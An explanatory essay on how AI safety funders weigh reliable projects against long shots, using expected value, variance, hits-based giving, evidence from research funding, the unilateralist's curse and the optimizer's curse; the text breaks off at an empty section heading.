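# Should AI safety effort go to the safest bets?

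## What a safe bet means in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns catastrophes, such as the two named in Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control. Nobody knows which projects would prevent them, and there are too few people to run or judge all the plausible ones. Funders and researchers therefore have to choose, often between work that will probably help a little and work that will probably fail but could help enormously.

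In practice, the choice is often between technical research and policy, and technical work has a reputation as the safer bet. The argument is that a failed research project usually wastes some money and time, while a failed political campaign can turn a party against the cause or leave a bad law in force. *Building technology to drive AI governance* also warns engineers that if they enter politics, they would give up their main advantage to work in a "crowded, intractable domain". Whether these are good reasons to prefer technical work depends on what "safe" means, and people use the word in several ways.

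### The two kinds of work and the people who choose

Technical work is research and engineering to make AI systems safe. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic, listed 39 projects he would like to see. Not all are technical, but typical technical ones include training deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, and building classifiers that block jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). His case for this sort of work is that a team can now usually tell whether it has solved its problem, whereas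 the work used to be frustrating theory with little feedback.

Policy work tries to change the rules and institutions that govern AI. It ranges from drafting standards and advising congressional staff to lobbying and election spending. Even when a major law passes, it can fail to solve the problem it was meant to address. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* gives the example of the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they mainly addressed prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. Policy work also overlaps with technical work. A tool that measures how often models deceive their users is engineering, but much of its value may come from helping a regulator write an enforceable rule.

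Most of the money passes through a few large funders. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) were $168 million in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and $351 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Anthropic's stock market listing could bring more, since the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

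Grantmakers' attention is often scarcer than money. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. Grantmakers calculate less than one might expect and rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the record of similar grants, so a loose word like "safe" can easily sway a decision.

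Small donors can instead back public proposals directly on Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, or give to a pooled fund such as the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000. They can also disagree with large funders about what is risky. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), for example, argues that policy work is more promising than technical research, citing a "disturbingly high probability" that alignment research would not succeed before superintelligent AI arrived.

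Diversifying is hardest for researchers choosing a career, because one person can't easily spread a working life over ten projects. Many take advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving. In August 2024 the charity moved AI governance and policy above technical safety research in its ranking of careers, partly because many experts had become excited about technical people informing policy (80,000 Hours, *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, 2024). The charity did not base this ranking on policy being safe. Its review of US government careers lists a higher risk of accidental harm than in most other governance paths, but still recommends the career to people who suit it.

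### Expected value and variance

Two ideas from probability make the comparison more exact. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* introduces one with two imaginary $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

The expected value of a project is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For the certain grant, that is 500. For the gamble, it is (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000), which is also 500. Coefficient Giving would see the two as equally promising, and says it has no built-in preference for low or high risk. It calls the resulting willingness to fund many projects that will probably fail "hits-based giving".

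Variance measures how widely the possible results spread around that average. To calculate it, take each result's distance from the average, square it, and weight the squares by probability. The certain grant never departs from 500, so its variance is zero. For the gamble:

0.9 × (0 − 500)² + 0.1 × (5,000 − 500)² = 225,000 + 2,025,000 = 2,250,000

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in deaths prevented. It is 0 for the certain grant and 1,500 for the gamble.

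Nine tenths of the gamble's variance comes from the outcome in which it saves 5,000 people. Unexpectedly good outcomes raise variance in the same way as unexpectedly bad ones, so high variance is not in itself a sign of danger.

The natural way to measure AI safety work is by how much it changes the probability of catastrophe. A single project can change that probability only slightly, so it helps to count in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A project that cut the risk from 10% to 9.99% would remove one basis point.

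### Four things people mean by "safe"

A safe project often means one that is *likely to achieve something*. A jailbreak classifier is safe in this sense because its builders can attack it and count how many attacks get through. Backers of a federal licensing law get much weaker signals of success before the vote. The builders can be confident that their classifier works, but a working classifier doesn't necessarily make catastrophe less likely. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, thought that interpretability, alignment and security work was now more likely to help than to hurt, but that almost all of it was overwhelmingly likely not to matter in the end. Anyone who dislikes achieving nothing (an attitude called difference-making risk aversion) has to decide whether a working classifier counts as an achievement, or only a lower chance of catastrophe does.

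Others mean *low variance*. For example, a funder might pay an evaluations team to run its existing tests on each new model. The tests will catch more in some years than in others, but no plausible result would change the course of AI development. By contrast, *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* describes governance interventions as "obviously high-variance" because bad regulation can make things worse, political polarisation could be very damaging, centralising power raises the risk of authoritarian rule, and spreading it out raises the risk of misuse. Low variance alone doesn't make a grant worth funding, since a grant that is certain to achieve nothing also has zero variance. A funder who diversifies across many projects may also care less about the variance of each one, because independent successes and failures partly even out.

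A third meaning is *unlikely to do harm*, and the reputations of technical and policy work are a less reliable guide to this kind of safety than they seem. Policy work can be fairly safe in this sense when it consists of, say, a think-tank report on who should pay for AI accidents. 80,000 Hours points out that a misguided report is much easier to correct than a harmful policy is to reverse. Alignment research, on the other hand, can backfire. Karnofsky's examples are a method that draws people away from one that would have worked, and a partial success that convinces everyone the problem is solved. He puts the chance that a given AI safety project does more good than harm at barely above 50%, and he thinks technical researchers face the uncertainty of policy too, because their findings shape what governments do. Wiblin replied that the odds for good technical projects look more like 60 to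 40 over 20 to 50 years, as opposed to the whole future of humanity. Karnofsky largely agreed that a narrower aim makes such odds more reasonable, so much of their disagreement is about how far ahead to look.

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* describes a more specific way that technical work could do harm. If only cautious companies adopt new safety methods, and the methods slow them down, reckless companies take the lead. This conclusion depends heavily on the methods being burdensome. Karnofsky expects that many useful measures can impose so little burden that competitors could copy them, and the argument is much weaker where that is true. Still, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) took the worry seriously enough in *Safeguarding the safeguards* to advise governments and other public-interest institutions to support specifically the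 alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

Finally, a project can be safe because it is useful across many possible futures. Karnofsky compares two kinds of computer security. Protecting a model from theft does little good while a spy can steal a similar model from another company, so most of the benefit comes only once nearly every company is protected. Protecting models from sabotage helps even if only three companies in ten manage it, because the world then has three reliable sources of AI when it might have had none. A project's usefulness can also depend on politics. *The current bottleneck is political will* describes a spectrum of futures, from one where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures to one with a strong, enforced international agreement. Equipment for checking compliance with a treaty could be vital if there is such an agreement,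 but would be of little use if safety depends on those few employees.

### One project that is safe in some ways only

These properties don't have to come together. Take a free set of tests for deception in AI models, and suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that it has three possible results:

| What happens | Probability | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators or large customers act on the scores | 60% | falls by 2 basis points |
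| Nobody has to act, and companies advertise good scores as proof of safety | 30% | rises by 1 basis point |
| Developers ignore the tests | 10% | no change |

On average the tests lower the risk by 0.9 basis points, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. They will very probably make some difference, and probably a good one. Their effect varies much less than that of a law that might move the risk by tens of basis points in either direction. But there is a 30% chance that the tests make things worse, and they help only if someone with power uses the results. Coefficient Giving's hypothetical gamble has nearly the opposite profile. It will probably achieve nothing, and its possible outcomes vary enormously, but none of them is harmful.

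So a researcher who recommends the tests as a safe bet and a critic who calls them risky could agree on every number in the table.

### The question to settle

Expected value already accounts for most of this. The calculation includes the chance of success, counts harm as a negative result, and adds up a project's value in every future where it works, weighted by how likely each future is. A donor who values a project at a tenth of its potential because it has a 10% chance of working, then marks it down again because it will probably fail, has counted the same fact twice unless there is another reason for the second deduction. Some apparent caution is only a way to approximate the same calculation. Coefficient Giving, for example, looks at a grant's best and worst plausible cases because it can't put a probability on every outcome.

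Variance is the exception, because it can change without changing the expected value. Anyone who prefers the less variable of two bets with the same expected value is using a criterion other than expected value.

The question is whether any of the four properties is a reason to choose a project beyond what it adds to expected value. Suppose the certain grant in Coefficient Giving's pair would prevent only 400 deaths, while the gamble still had a one-in-ten chance of preventing 5,000. A funder who prefers the certain grant would prevent 100 fewer deaths on average, and needs to explain why certainty justifies that loss.

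## The case for funding likely failures

One influential view of philanthropy holds that donors shouldn't give up expected value for certainty. Holden Karnofsky set it out in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as its expected value was high enough. He also suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail, because a few enormous successes account for a large share of the good that donors do.

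If a grant has a 90% chance of achieving nothing, a success has to achieve more than ten times as much as a safe grant of the same size for the risky grant to be the better bet. Gaps that large are rare in many kinds of work. The best bus driver in a city doesn't carry ten times as many passengers as an average one. The case for risky grants depends on results being heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme results make up much of the total. Where that is true, a funder who turns down every likely failure will turn down many of the projects that could have mattered most.

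### Why the best grants might be long shots

Some of the support for funding likely failures is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, which may have saved a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment avoided it. Coefficient Giving now also cites the March of Dimes, a charity that funded Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine despite scientists' doubts.

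Successes on this scale could make up for many failed grants. Coefficient Giving's imaginary safe grant prevents 500 deaths for $1 million. At that rate, saving a billion lives would offset $2 trillion of grants that achieved nothing, or $20 billion even if the Rockefeller Foundation deserves only 1% of the credit.

Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies, expect most of them to disappoint, and make most of their money from a few huge successes. Donors face a similar problem, since they also have to divide a limited sum among projects with very uncertain results. They may be even better placed to take risks, because they don't need a financial return and can wait decades for a project to succeed.

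Donors are also freer than most institutions to fund projects that may fail. Governments answer to voters and companies answer to shareholders, so both have reason to avoid projects that would look foolish if they failed. That leaves some good long shots without money. An idea with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal has probably found a funder already. AI companies, for example, have a commercial reason to build classifiers that block jailbreaks, so a donor who pays for another one may add little, even though the project will probably work.

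Coefficient Giving now makes a milder case than Karnofsky did. It expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to produce a disproportionate share of the good. It also accepts a practical reason to lean towards lower-risk work, because its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic and failed bets can have real downsides. The organisation is therefore more cautious than "more than 90% likely to fail" suggests, though it still does not consider risk in itself a reason against a grant.

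### Telling good long shots from bad ones

Most projects that will probably fail wouldn't achieve much if they succeeded, so a willingness to fail doesn't help a funder choose among them. In the Open Philanthropy essay, Karnofsky also declined to require the usual safeguards of strong evidence, expert agreement or a convincing public explanation, because he thought such requirements would have ruled out the biggest successes of the past. He didn't put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest either. In a small field, the people who understand a proposal best are often friends of the people who wrote it. He wanted staff to disclose these ties to decision-makers and look hard for opposing views, but he accepted a real risk of being overconfident and underinformed.

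In place of these safeguards, Karnofsky wanted funders to know a field very well. His ideal grant begins with a trusted specialist who is excited about someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate. The specialist can imagine the approach having a massive effect, and has already thought about how to answer a sceptical colleague who asks how it might go wrong. He wanted as few people as possible to make the final decision, because a compromise among many tends to be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary.

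Funders should also consider a project's best and worst plausible cases. The best case, in which the project fully achieves its long-term goals, gives a rough idea of its importance. The worst case is the damage the project could do if it were badly misguided, which helps a funder decide how much checking to do.

Coefficient Giving has kept most of these rules and added some that are easier to check. It looks for people with strong track records, and it doesn't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. Staff forecast the odds that grants will succeed and track how those forecasts turn out.

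Suppose two researchers each propose a method for reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings, and each has a 5% chance of success. The first has built useful tools before and plans to spend the first year hiding a known goal in a small model to see whether the method can find it. The second has no track record and no test that could show that the method doesn't work. These rules favour the first researcher, although both projects are equally likely to fail.

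Neglect is harder to interpret. When no other funder wants an idea, it may be valuable but overlooked, or it may have been rejected for good reasons. Karnofsky warned that funders with a superficial understanding of a field would tend to collect the second kind of project. His remedy was to get to know the other funders, which helps only if they're willing to explain their refusals.

Even with these rules, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a funder has good judgment without looking at its results. Good and bad judgment can both lead a funder to choose unusual projects with little evidence, few other backers and a high failure rate.

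### What the successes can and can't show

Coefficient Giving cites three hits of its own. In 2017 it began funding David Baker's protein design lab at the University of Washington, which was struggling to get sustained support for its machine learning plans. The lab later built tools that are now central to the field, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The funder also backed early campaigns to loosen restrictions on house building, which later contributed to major reforms in California and New York City. Campaigns it funded against the worst forms of confinement on factory farms won cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies.

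Not all of these were equally long shots. Baker was already a leader in his field, so the gamble was mainly on his methods. The farm campaigns had little money from other donors, but they took up a large part of the funder's own early giving. They received 12.5% of its grants outside the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, according to a 2016 count by Peter Wildeford in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*

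Coefficient Giving is open about some failures too. Its grants for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, have advanced the science of controlling malaria but haven't yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came through. Many of its science projects finish without advancing their field, and others stall.

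A list of successes can't give a hit rate, meaning the share of long shots that succeed, because it leaves out the failures. Suppose a foundation advertises three hits, each of which did 100 times as much good as a safe grant of the same size, and its other grants achieved nothing. If it made 100 grants in total, its giving was three times as good as playing safe, but if it made 1,000, its giving was less than a third as good.

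The historical examples have this problem too. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy essay, Karnofsky conceded that they might suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from successes that were remembered. He argued that the examples didn't come from a huge pool, because each donor was probably among the most prominent in their area before making the famous gift. That limits the number of donors to consider, but not the number of other projects they funded, which also belong in the calculation.

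The benefits of the Green Revolution may be large enough to outweigh nearly any number of failures. If so, philanthropy as a whole has been a good bet, but a funder today doesn't know its own chance of finding anything comparable.

Even a properly counted hit rate means little without a baseline. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) counted a biomedical topic as a success if the yearly number of papers on it roughly tripled over three years and reached at least 100. Only 1.4% of the topics he tracked passed. In the narrower pool from which his detection tool picks topics, a random choice would have passed 22.3% of the time. A funder whose topics succeeded 21% of the time would therefore have 15 times the success rate of all tracked topics, but would have done slightly worse than picking at random from the narrower pool.

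Gracia also looked at the 20 topics that appeared in the most grants from each of eight research funders. Their success rates ranged from 20.8% to 35.8% across the funders, so at least one funder did no better than chance within the narrower pool. This is weak evidence about the funders' judgment, because Gracia's company has its own tool to promote, the way he matched topic names may have put grant texts at a disadvantage, and a fashionable topic can attract many papers without being worth much.

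Wildeford proposed a more direct test of hits-based giving in the same 2016 post. He worried that a funder with poor judgment would in effect be giving at random, and that even in a promising field the average project might be worse than a well-tested charity. He suggested taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their biggest hits, and dividing it by everything they had spent, including on failures. He offered $1,500 to the first person who answered the question to his satisfaction.

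By March 2017 Wildeford and a colleague had a more detailed plan. A volunteer would choose five large foreign-aid funders that bet on hits and five that relied on proven methods, then select four grants from each. Wildeford and his colleague would rank the 40 grants without knowing who had made them, so that a funder's reputation couldn't sway them. This would have been a fairer comparison than a list of famous successes. But all 40 would have come from the funders' largest grants, and half would have been chosen because they looked likely to have had the most impact. The plan would therefore have missed small early bets and couldn't have produced a true hit rate.

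The project ran out of data before it could produce a result. In August 2017, Wildeford reported that most foundations had no public digital record of their grants, and that existing records usually began after 2000.

Coefficient Giving's internal forecasts could provide some of the missing evidence. If its staff gave 100 grants a 10% chance of success and about ten succeeded, that would be good evidence that they can judge the odds of long shots. It would show much less about whether the successes were valuable enough to justify the money spent on the failures.

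### Evidence from research funding

Scientific research is a better source of evidence, because papers and citations leave a public record of successes and failures. The best-known study, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), compared two ways of funding leading biomedical scientists in the United States.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder in the field, typically funds a particular project for three to five years. Its reviewers want preliminary results and are hard on failure when a grant comes up for renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, chooses people instead of projects. It usually appoints them for five years, lets them change direction and reviews them leniently the first time. Anyone it drops gets two more years of funding.

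The study opens with an example of the caution that HHMI tries to avoid. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into that project anyway, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques. This is another success chosen after the fact, so the statistical comparison matters more.

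Azoulay and colleagues began with 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995, and a comparison group of 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who still relied largely on NIH grants. The HHMI scientists already had better records, so a simple comparison would have overstated the programme's effect. The researchers therefore removed 49 people who had no good match in the other group, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees. For most outcomes, they compared how each group's results changed after the appointments.

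| Papers published after appointment | HHMI scientists compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | 55% more |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| "Flops", cited less than the scientist's own worst earlier paper | 35% more |

We would expect this pattern if HHMI's approach encouraged bolder work. The advantage was largest among the most successful papers, but HHMI scientists also had more flops and moved further from their old topics. Flops rose only slightly faster than total output, though. The flops estimate comes from a simpler method than the other three, and on a comparable method HHMI scientists published about 25% more papers overall.

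For about three years after the appointments, the two groups produced similar numbers of papers, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. That delay is a problem for AI safety funders who expect the most important decisions about AI to come sooner.

HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, so it may have picked people who were about to do bolder work anyway. It also gave them generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded researchers. Most importantly, HHMI funded people with exceptional records, so the results are a good argument for giving an accomplished alignment researcher five years of freedom, but a weaker one for funding an unknown team whose project has a 5% chance of working.

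Researchers have since mostly studied whether funders are too cautious. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, reviewed evidence from several countries and concluded that unconventional projects are at a disadvantage. One study of ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation found that individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals similarly, but after the panel meetings novel ones were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded. About 21% of all proposals succeeded. This fits Karnofsky's suspicion of group decisions. Some funders are now trying "golden tickets", which let each panel member approve one proposal alone.

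The NIH seems to penalise risk-taking even by scientists it has already funded. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 grant periods from 1980 to 2015 and measured risk in four ways, such as how far a scientist had moved from earlier work. Depending on the measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. In their updated summary, they report a larger penalty for new investigators.

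But a penalty for risk would be reasonable if risky projects were worse on average, and there is some evidence that they are. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of chemistry which found that research in unexplored areas was more likely both to have a high impact and to fail. The failures were common enough that safer work seemed to offer researchers better expected rewards. Another study found that the impact of scientists' work falls steeply as they move further from their previous work. But a third study found that papers citing unusual combinations of journals earned more citations on average, though their citation counts also varied more.

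Azoulay and Greenblatt say there is little evidence that society would be better off if funders took more risks. Their own results are slight evidence that it would be, because when the NIH renewed risky grants, patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer grants.

A newer evaluation, Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, covers the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which since 2019 has offered €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of high-risk, unconventional research. Reviewers don't see applicants' names at first, a jury picks out the proposals worth funding, and a partial lottery then chooses among them. Citation results varied significantly more than they did for the fund's ordinary grants. About a quarter of the researchers said their projects had failed to achieve their original aims. That is far below Karnofsky's 90%, although researchers may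 be generous when they judge their own work. The evaluation did not establish that the average result was higher, and expected value depends on the average.

This research is fairly good evidence that panels reject some long shots they should fund, especially from people with strong records. It doesn't show that long shots are generally better than safe projects. It applies more easily to technical AI safety research than to policy work, where there is no equivalent of the citation record and people rarely get a second try under the same conditions.

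### Where the venture capital analogy breaks down

A venture capitalist who invests $1 million in a startup can lose at most $1 million, while the possible gain has no fixed limit. A donor's own loss is also limited to the money, but a donor who is trying to do good has to count the effects on everyone else, and a failed AI safety project can leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it.

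Take a project with a 10% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 20 basis points. If it does nothing the rest of the time, it lowers the risk by 2 basis points on average. Now suppose that it has a 30% chance of backfiring and raising the risk by 5 basis points. The average benefit drops to half a basis point:

(0.1 × 20) − (0.3 × 5) = 0.5

If the backfire would raise the risk by 7 basis points instead, the project does slightly more harm than good on average, even though the chance and benefit of success are unchanged. A funder who treated every failure as having no effect, as venture capitalists do, would fund all three versions.

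A project can backfire by creating false confidence. Publishing dangerous information is an even clearer case, because nobody can take it back. If a mathematical theory of alignment fails, though, the most likely loss is a few researchers' time. The venture analogy works much better for such a theory than for a paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards.

Hits can also be harmful. Karnofsky noted that his historical examples were about the size of a donor's impact, whether or not it was good. One was conservative donors' long campaign to change the American legal profession, which some readers will regard as a triumph and others as a disaster. Investors don't have this problem, because a startup that returns 100 times their stake is plainly a good investment.

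Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that risk and reward are not systematically linked in science as they are in investing, where people usually won't accept more risk unless they expect a better return. Their example is the Human Genome Project, which was very likely to succeed and enormously valuable. A funder who seeks out projects that are likely to fail, assuming the rewards must be larger, may overlook projects like that one.

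The startup analogy understates the value of failed research. When a startup collapses, its investors may get nothing back, but other scientists can learn from an experiment that didn't work. Vingre found that failed projects in the Austrian programme had led to new methods and collaborations, and that most researchers had no trouble publishing their results. A failed interpretability project might save another team two years if its researchers publish what went wrong.

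### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia. Plenty of other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, and his opinion decided the matter because he was the one who acted. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises even when everyone means well. Suppose several funders are considering the same harmful project, and any of them could pay for it alone. Each estimates its value honestly, but some estimates are too high. The project goes ahead if just one funder thinks it's worthwhile, so the group will fund too many bad projects even though no funder is biased.

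To put numbers on it, suppose the project's true value is −1 and each funder's error follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A funder will mistake the project for a good one if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 15.9% of the time. If there are N funders and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is:

1 − (1 − 0.159)^N

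The chance that somebody funds a harmful project is 16% with one funder, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten. New donors can therefore raise this chance even if they are just as careful as the existing ones. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same adviser and made the same errors, the chance would still be 16%.

The unilateralist's curse especially affects hits-based funders because they look for projects that others have passed over. If four careful funders have already rejected a proposal, a fifth that likes it should ask whether it has noticed something they missed or has made the largest error. Expected value calculations can account for this. Bostrom and colleagues show that when several people could act alone, each should require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of their model, where good and bad projects are equally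 common, the estimated value needed to act rises from zero for a lone funder to 0.54 for two and 1 for four, where 1 is the typical size of an error.

Funders could also share their reasons with one another or agree to follow the majority. In the example with five funders, majority rule would cut the chance of the harmful project going ahead from 58% to about 3%.

But majority rule also blocks good ideas that look strange. Imagine an excellent project whose merits are so hard to see that each of five funders has only a 20% chance of recognising them. The project has a 67% chance of being funded if any one funder can approve it, but only a 6% chance if it needs three votes. A golden ticket helps both this project and a harmful one, because either needs only one enthusiast to approve it.

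History seems to support the enthusiasts. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember bold successes better than bold failures, especially if the successes were rarer but more dramatic. The same survivorship bias makes it hard to judge philanthropy by its famous successes. They add that past societies may have been so hostile to independent thinking that a push towards it did some good, which may be less true of science today.

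Hits-based funders have a more practical answer, which is to check the worst plausible case before making a grant. Coefficient Giving looks for projects where even partial success could be very valuable and the worst case is acceptable. If the worst case for a theory project is two wasted years, the curse hardly matters, and the funder can trust its own judgment over everyone else's. If a project could spread dangerous information, the funder has good reason to stop and find out why others said no. This check would let through most of the long shots in technical research while catching many of the projects where the venture analogy misleads most.

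However, the check depends on the judgment of the person doing it, and the curse affects estimates of harm as well as benefit. Austin also considered the worst case and thought it was mild. It's easy to invent a story in which almost any ambitious AI project ends in disaster, so the result depends heavily on which stories a funder finds plausible, and an enthusiast is badly placed to decide that alone. If a grant could do lasting damage, the most useful person to describe the worst case may be someone who has already declined to fund it.

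## Distrusting estimates of long shots

The unilateralist's curse arises when several funders judge the same project. A single funder who compares many projects has a similar problem, which leads some people to prefer safer bets even though they agree that funders should maximise expected value. Nobody can observe the expected value of a long shot, so funders estimate it, often by multiplying several guesses together. The projects with the highest estimates may be the ones that funders have overestimated most.

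### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased (their errors average zero). In their example, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed (bell-shaped) error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 on average. With 30 worthless options, the highest estimate would average about 2.

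The curse makes people too optimistic about the option they choose, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), but it doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Choosing the project with the highest estimate goes wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated an evaluator choosing among 30 charitable projects. The projects' true effects all came from the same bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 "grounded" projects and 200 for the 15 "speculative" ones. Over 10,000 runs, an evaluator who compared the best-looking project of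 each type and took the higher estimate picked the speculative one 93% of the time, and was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

titotal reached this result by assuming that speculative projects are no better on average than grounded ones, and that their true effects vary no more widely. People who favour hits-based giving would dispute the second assumption in particular.

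Funders can't avoid the optimizer's curse by using informal judgment instead of calculations. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that informal judgment also involves uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. A grantmaker who reads 40 proposals and funds the most exciting one has probably chosen one that is less good than it seems.

### Correcting an estimate for its unreliability

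The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with what the funder would have expected before seeing it. Karnofsky argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), five years before his essay on hits-based giving. He compared a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary ones at the site's average of 3.66. With these added, three 5-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

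Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post. Call a project's true value θ. Before seeing any estimate, the funder thinks θ follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Statisticians call this the prior. The funder then sees an estimate x, which equals θ plus an error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of t. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each possible θ is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of seeing x if that θ were correct:

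p(θ | x) ∝ exp(−(θ − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x − θ)² / 2t²)

This is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the slope to zero gives (θ − m) / s² = (x − θ) / t², and solving for θ gives:

corrected value = m + w(x − m), where w = s² / (s² + t²)

The weight w is the fraction of the distance from the prior to the estimate that the funder should move. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

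Suppose AI safety projects of a certain size lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 basis point on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An evaluations project is estimated to lower it by 2 basis points, with an error of 0.5. An alignment theory project is estimated to lower it by 10, with an error of 5.

| Project | Estimate | Error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
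| Evaluations | 2 | 0.5 | 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 | 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |
| Alignment theory | 10 | 5 | 1 / 26 ≈ 0.04 | 1 + 9/26 ≈ 1.35 |

The theory project looked five times as good as the evaluations project, but after the correction it is the worse choice. Its estimate would have to be above 21.8 for it to be the better one. A funder who tried to be conservative by cutting the theory estimate by 75% would still have valued it at 2.5 and chosen it. One of Karnofsky's main complaints was that discounts people pick by feel may seem harsh and still be far too small.

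The formula also gives funders a reason to pay for better evidence. If a pilot study reduced the theory project's error from 5 to 2 and the estimate stayed at 10, its corrected value would rise to 2.8.

When titotal applied the correction to the simulated charities, the evaluator chose a grounded project about 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two types about 75% of the time. Even though the model is unfavourable to long shots, the corrected ranking did better than a rule of ignoring speculative projects, because the evaluator could still pick one when its estimate was high enough.

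Even if long shots are better on average, the most promising option may still be a safer bet. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagined 1,000 health programmes with fairly precise trials and 1,000 with trials three times as noisy, and made the second group one standard deviation better on average. Once the results were corrected for noise, the most promising programme was still likely to come from the first group, because precise trials are much better at identifying exceptional programmes.

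### What if extreme results are common?

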